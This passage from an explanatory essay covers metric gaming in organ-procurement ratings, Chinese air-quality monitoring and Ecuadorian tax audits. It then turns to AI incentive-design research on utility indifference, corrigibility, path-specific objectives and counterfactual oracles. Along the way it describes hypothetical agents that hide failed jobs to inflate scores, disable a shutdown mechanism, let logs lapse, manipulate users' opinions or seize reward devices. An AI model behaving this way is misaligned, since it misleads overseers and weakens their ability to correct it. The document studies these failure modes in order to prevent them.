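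OPOs still have some influence over the numerator of the donation rate. A person counts as a donor if at least one organ is transplanted, or if the OPO recovers the pancreas for research. Five extra research pancreases, each from a person who donated no other organ, would raise the donation rate from 14% to 15% without any more transplants. CMS has proposed excluding pancreases used for one kind of research from the transplantation rate. According to Hall Render's *Proposed OPO Rule Signals Broad Operational and Compliance Changes* (2026), they would still count towards the donation rate because a statute requires it.

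#### Objections to the new count

Death certificates are hard for an OPO to manipulate, but they contain less medical detail than its own files, so the new count includes people whose medical conditions ruled out donation. Suppose two areas each have 500 deaths on the list and 60 donors, but 100 of the dead in the first area and 200 in the second could not have donated. Both OPOs score 12%, even though the first found donors in 15% of the cases where donation was possible and the second in 20%.

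CMS replied that the count can still be used to compare OPOs because it correlates highly with one that leaves those people out. Rosenthal (2026), in *Statistical Behavior of the Rank-order and Tiering Metric*, ran 10,000 simulations of how the two counts might differ. At least two of the fewer than 60 OPOs changed tier in every simulation, and the median number that changed was ten. Even when the two counts correlate highly and most of the ranking stays the same, OPOs close to a boundary can be put in the wrong tier.

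JD Supra's *CMS Proposes Revised Conditions for Coverage for Organ Procurement Organizations* explains that an OPO in the top 25% on both rates keeps its territory, one below the median on either rate loses its certification, and the others must compete to keep their territories. A group of OPOs sued in 2025, arguing that factors beyond their control substantially influence the rates, according to Bloomberg Law's *Organ Transplant Groups Sue to Block HHS ‘Hunger Games’ Rule* (2025). Their trade association, AOPO, also complains that the published performance data are more than two years old.

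Performance on the new measures has improved. CMS (2026) reports that the number of OPOs in the top tier doubled from 15 to 30 between 2021 and 2023. More than a quarter of OPOs can be in the top tier because the cut-offs come from an earlier year's results. But every OPO faced the new rule, so there is no comparison group to show how many would have improved without it.

#### Where the rule stood in late 2026

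The first four-year cycle under the new measures ended on 31 July 2026, but CMS put off acting on the lower tiers until it revises the rule. In August it still expected to finish the revision late in the year, according to Mintz's *The OPO Rule and Your Hospital's Business Model* (2026). The revision would attach each tier to a territory rather than to the organization that runs it. CMS (2026) plans to begin recertifying or decertifying OPOs in the lower two tiers once the revision takes effect, 60 days after publication. Current agreements expire in January 2027, and CMS says it will extend them where a handover needs more time.

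In June, four lawsuits against the 2020 rule were in progress. Crowell & Moring's *Jurisdiction Under Scrutiny in OPO Challenge to 2020 Final Rule* (2026) describes the first, in Florida, where the judge had yet to decide whether the court could hear the case before CMS had penalized anyone. By October, a Florida judge had let the rule go ahead, according to Law360's *Organ Procurement Rule Could Spur 'Perverse Incentives'*.

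Neither rate measures how an OPO treats dying patients and their families, and an OPO that pressed a family into consenting would raise both. Mintz reports that CMS is watching for rushed consent conversations. In August 2026, the government moved to decertify an OPO called Network for Hope over patient safety failures (Mukherjee, 2026, *HHS moves to decertify organ procurement group over patient safety failures*). CMS needs separate evidence for such cases, because a reliable count of deaths does not reveal them.

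### When the agent can do business with the recorder

Death certificates are kept for reasons unrelated to evaluating organ procurement organizations (OPOs), and OPOs have little to do with the people who fill them in. An evaluator that instead hires an outside recorder to watch the agent has to prevent the recorder and the agent from doing each other favours.

China's central government judges city leaders partly on air quality, and the cities used to run the monitoring stations themselves. Some officials sprayed water near the sensors to lower the readings, and officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. In 2016 the central government handed nearly all the stations to six private firms. It paid the firms itself and gave each one cities scattered across several provinces to make close ties with local officials less likely.

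The reform left the firms free to sell other services to the cities they monitored. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, collected 431 contracts that local environmental bureaus signed with the six firms between 2015 and 2018. They compared each city's contracts with its assigned firm to its contracts with the other five. Before the reform, a city and a firm that ever did business had a 12.5% chance of signing a contract in any quarter. After the reform, the chance of a contract with the assigned firm rose by 16.6 percentage points relative to the others. The increase came mainly from cities whose party secretary was 57 or younger at the 2018 National People's Congress, and so still eligible for promotion.

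After a city signed such a contract, pollution readings from its stations fell by 3.3% to 5%, depending on the measure. Satellite estimates of pollution within ten kilometres of each station did not change significantly. This is a case of false readings rather than missing ones, but the firms' independence was meant to prevent both.

The satellite result alone would be weak evidence, because satellite estimates follow the ground readings only loosely and could miss a small improvement. But the ground readings dropped soon after the first contract and had shown no such decline before it. The share of factories penalized for air pollution each quarter also rose by 1.8 percentage points, from a base of 2.9%, among those 30 to 45 kilometres from a station, while it hardly changed among those within 15 kilometres. A city that was really cleaning the air around its monitors would probably have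 penalized more of the nearby factories.

Fisman and colleagues estimate that collusion undid 65% to 130% of the improvement in air quality in cities with these contracts. The estimate is very rough because it uses only cities that were dirtier to begin with and compares results from those cities with another study's estimate of how much real-time monitoring had improved air quality.

*Informed Enforcement* (Axbard and Deng, 2020) showed that station readings matched satellite data more closely after outside firms took over. Each additional monitor in a city increased enforcement by about 20% and reduced pollution by about 3%, and both effects were larger under outside control. The reform could help even though some cities then found a way to influence the people handling the equipment, because officials no longer handled it themselves.

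The central government could have barred each firm from selling to the cities it monitored. Fisman and colleagues suggest that such a ban might have discouraged firms from bidding for the monitoring work.

### When an outside record covers only part of the score

A score can combine a number that the agent can't influence with one that it can. Profit, for example, is revenue minus costs. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) studies what happened when Ecuador's tax authority checked only firms' revenue. The authority compared tax returns with information from third parties and wrote to firms that seemed to have declared too little.

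Many firms then amended their returns. When the letter gave the third-party figure, they tended to raise their reported revenue to match it. But for every extra dollar of revenue, they also reported 96 cents of extra costs, which were harder for the authority to verify. Suppose a firm had declared $100,000 of revenue and $90,000 of costs, and the authority found that its revenue was really $150,000. If it responded like the average firm, it would declare $138,000 of costs, and its taxable profit would rise from $10,000 to only $12,000.

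Some of the added costs may have been real. A firm that hides half its sales may also hide the purchases that went into them, so that the two totals look consistent. But it would be surprising if forgotten costs so nearly matched the revenue the authority had discovered.

OPOs are in a similar position, because the denominator of their rate is an outside count but they can partly influence the numerator. In both cases the evaluator should check every number in the formula, since securing one leaves the agent with the same reason to change the others.

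### Which variables an agent gains by controlling

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, provide a way to look for such openings. They draw a *causal influence diagram*, in which an arrow runs from one variable to another if the first directly affects the second. The company with 100 jobs has this diagram, where "record" means which outcomes reach the company:

- action → outcomes → score
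- action → record → score

The agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if arrows lead from its action to that variable and from there to the score. Here, outcomes and the record each lie on such a path. If the agent hides jobs after seeing them fail, an arrow also leads from outcomes to the record, which adds a third path.

Under the paper's exact definition, an agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable when the expected score of its best action would change if that variable had the value some other action would have given it and everything else stayed the same.

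When the company leaves hidden jobs out, policy B scores best, with 80. With the same outcomes but a complete record, like the one policy A produces, B would score 62, so it gains by controlling the record.

When a camera's battery alone determines what gets recorded, the diagram has no arrow from the robot's action to the record. The robot may still respond to a dead battery. *Agent Incentives* treats this separately, because an agent can respond to a variable without being able to influence it.

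China's reform removed the arrow from city officials to the monitoring equipment. But the contracts created another path, because the city could influence the firm's income, and through it the readings and the city leader's evaluation. The method can only find paths that someone has included in the diagram, and the reform's designers had apparently not included this one.

A path shows that an incentive is possible, but whether it exists depends on the rewards and probabilities. An evaluator who can't remove the path can therefore try to choose rewards that eliminate the incentive.

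### Making the agent indifferent to being recorded

In *Utility Indifference* (2010), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed a method for an AI system that its makers can destroy with explosives. Such a system would normally have a reason to disable the explosives. Armstrong's method changes what the system maximizes so that its expected value is the same whether or not the detonator works.

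The same idea applies to a company that pays *v* points for each hidden job. An agent is indifferent on average to hiding a job with outcome *y* when

*v* = the expected value of *y*, given everything the agent knows when it decides whether to hide the job.

For policy B's hard jobs, that value is its success rate of 0.2. A hidden easy job would have to pay 0.9.

The reward for a hidden job has to account for what the agent knows. If B learned to hide only jobs that had already failed, the expected value of a hidden job would be 0. If the company still gave 0.2 points for each one, B would receive 54 + 8 + 6 = 68 points, six more than its true score.

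The compensation also has to depend on the work the agent does. If every hidden hard job earned 0.2, the agent could hide a job, do no work on it and still receive the 0.2. An outside evaluator would need to know how well the hidden work was likely to have gone, which is close to the information it lacks. Armstrong's design avoids some of this difficulty by building the compensation into the agent's calculations, using the agent's own expectations. That works only if the designer can write down the agent's goals, and developers do not train language models by specifying goals this way.

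An indifferent agent doesn't hide records to raise its score, but it doesn't protect them either. If keeping a log lowers its score by 0.01 points per job, switching the log off raises its score by a point over 100 jobs. If the log breaks, the agent has no reason to fix it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes the same weakness in an AI system designed to be indifferent to a shutdown button. The system had no incentive to keep the button working.

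Indifference can also distort an agent's plans. Armstrong's system behaves as if the explosion will never happen, so it does not prepare for the explosion, even in ways its makers would want.

### Scoring only some of the agent's effects

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, let an agent earn reward only through effects its designer approves of. The designer first marks as "delicate" the variables that the agent shouldn't use to raise its score. In a system that recommends articles, users' opinions could be one such variable. The system could earn more clicks by finding articles that suit its users, or by changing their opinions so that they click more.

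The designer chooses a baseline action and works out what value the delicate variable would have had under it. The agent's score uses that value, while every other variable still responds to the agent's actual actions. For the recommender, the designer would estimate how often users would click if their opinions had stayed as they were. Changing people's opinions would then not raise the system's score.

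If the record is the delicate variable, the objective is

score(outcomes under the agent's action, record under the baseline action).

The next table applies this to the 100 jobs, with the company leaving unrecorded jobs out of the average:

| Record used in the score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one each policy produces | 66 | 80 | 74 |
| Complete, as under A | 66 | 62 | 74 |
| Only 10 of the 40 hard jobs, chosen as under B | 81.4 | 80 | 84.3 |
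| No hard jobs | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The second row gives every policy its true score. The third row is missing 30 jobs but still ranks the policies correctly, because the same jobs are missing for every policy. However, the gaps between the scores are smaller, so the agent has less reason to improve at hard jobs, and in the last row it has no reason to. A baseline can therefore remove the incentive to hide and still leave important work out of the score.

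The designer must be able to calculate the objective. To give B its 62 points, the company must know the outcomes of the jobs that B's behaviour hid. This is possible in a simulator where the designer can see everything, and an agent trained there might behave the same way in real work. Otherwise, the designer needs a causal model to predict the missing outcomes. If the model overestimates how well hidden jobs go, the agent again gains by hiding them.

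The method removes a reason to control the delicate variable but doesn't prevent the agent from affecting it. A recommender with no incentive to change people's opinions may still change them by accident. Similarly, an agent may overwrite its logs as a side effect of finishing a job the fastest way, and the objective wouldn't penalize this.

### Scoring answers that nobody reads

*Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) considers an *oracle*, an AI system that only answers questions. An oracle can still affect the world, because people act on its answers. If its reward depends on accuracy, it may get the most reward by giving a self-fulfilling answer.

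Suppose investors ask an oracle for next month's price of a share. The result depends on the answer and on whether anyone reads it:

| Oracle's answer | Price if nobody reads it | Price if investors read it |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $50 | $55 |
| $10 | $50 | $10 |

If investors always read the answer, the forecast of $10 is perfectly accurate because it sets off a panic that makes it come true, while the honest-looking forecast of $50 is off by $5.

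Their *counterfactual oracle* removes this incentive with a random draw. After the oracle answers, a device erases the answer with a small probability ε, such as 1%, before anyone can see it. A program later compares the erased answer with what really happened and issues the reward. In the other 99% of cases people read the answer, and the oracle gets a reward of zero. The expected reward is

ε × (expected accuracy when the answer is erased) + (1 − ε) × 0.

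The oracle can't change ε, so its best answer is the one that would be most accurate if nobody read it, which is $50 in the example. Replacing the zero with any other fixed number wouldn't change the best answer. Changing the fixed payments for hidden jobs could change what was best for the agent, because it could choose how many jobs to hide.

The oracle has no incentive to go unrecorded, even though only 1% of its answers are scored, compared with the 70% recorded under policy B. A reward defined on very few cases doesn't create this incentive if chance picks the cases and the agent can't influence the selection. The same reasoning supports random audits, but auditors usually examine work that has already affected people, whereas the oracle's scored answers never reach anyone.

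The design works only if the oracle cannot tell in advance which answers the device will erase. Otherwise, it could answer those carefully and the others carelessly. The erasure must also be complete, because if a technician glanced at the answers, the oracle would again have an incentive to influence readers. The true answer must become known later, in a form that a program can compare with the oracle's.

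The oracle must also care only about its reward for the current question. If it valued future rewards, it could use an answer that people do read to make later questions easier, or to get control of the device that issues the rewards. A designer would have to make sure that training didn't produce such longer-term goals, since the random draw doesn't prevent them.

Even when every condition holds, the oracle's answers predict only what will happen if nobody reads them. If a city asks how many people will die in next week's flood, the oracle predicts the number of deaths without its warning. That prediction is useful, though it will turn out wrong if the city reads it and evacuates people in time. But the city can't use the same method to ask how many will die after it has read the answer and acted on it. If the city asks which of two evacuation plans would work better, the program could check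 only the plan that the city went on to use, and only in the rare cases where the city never saw the advice.
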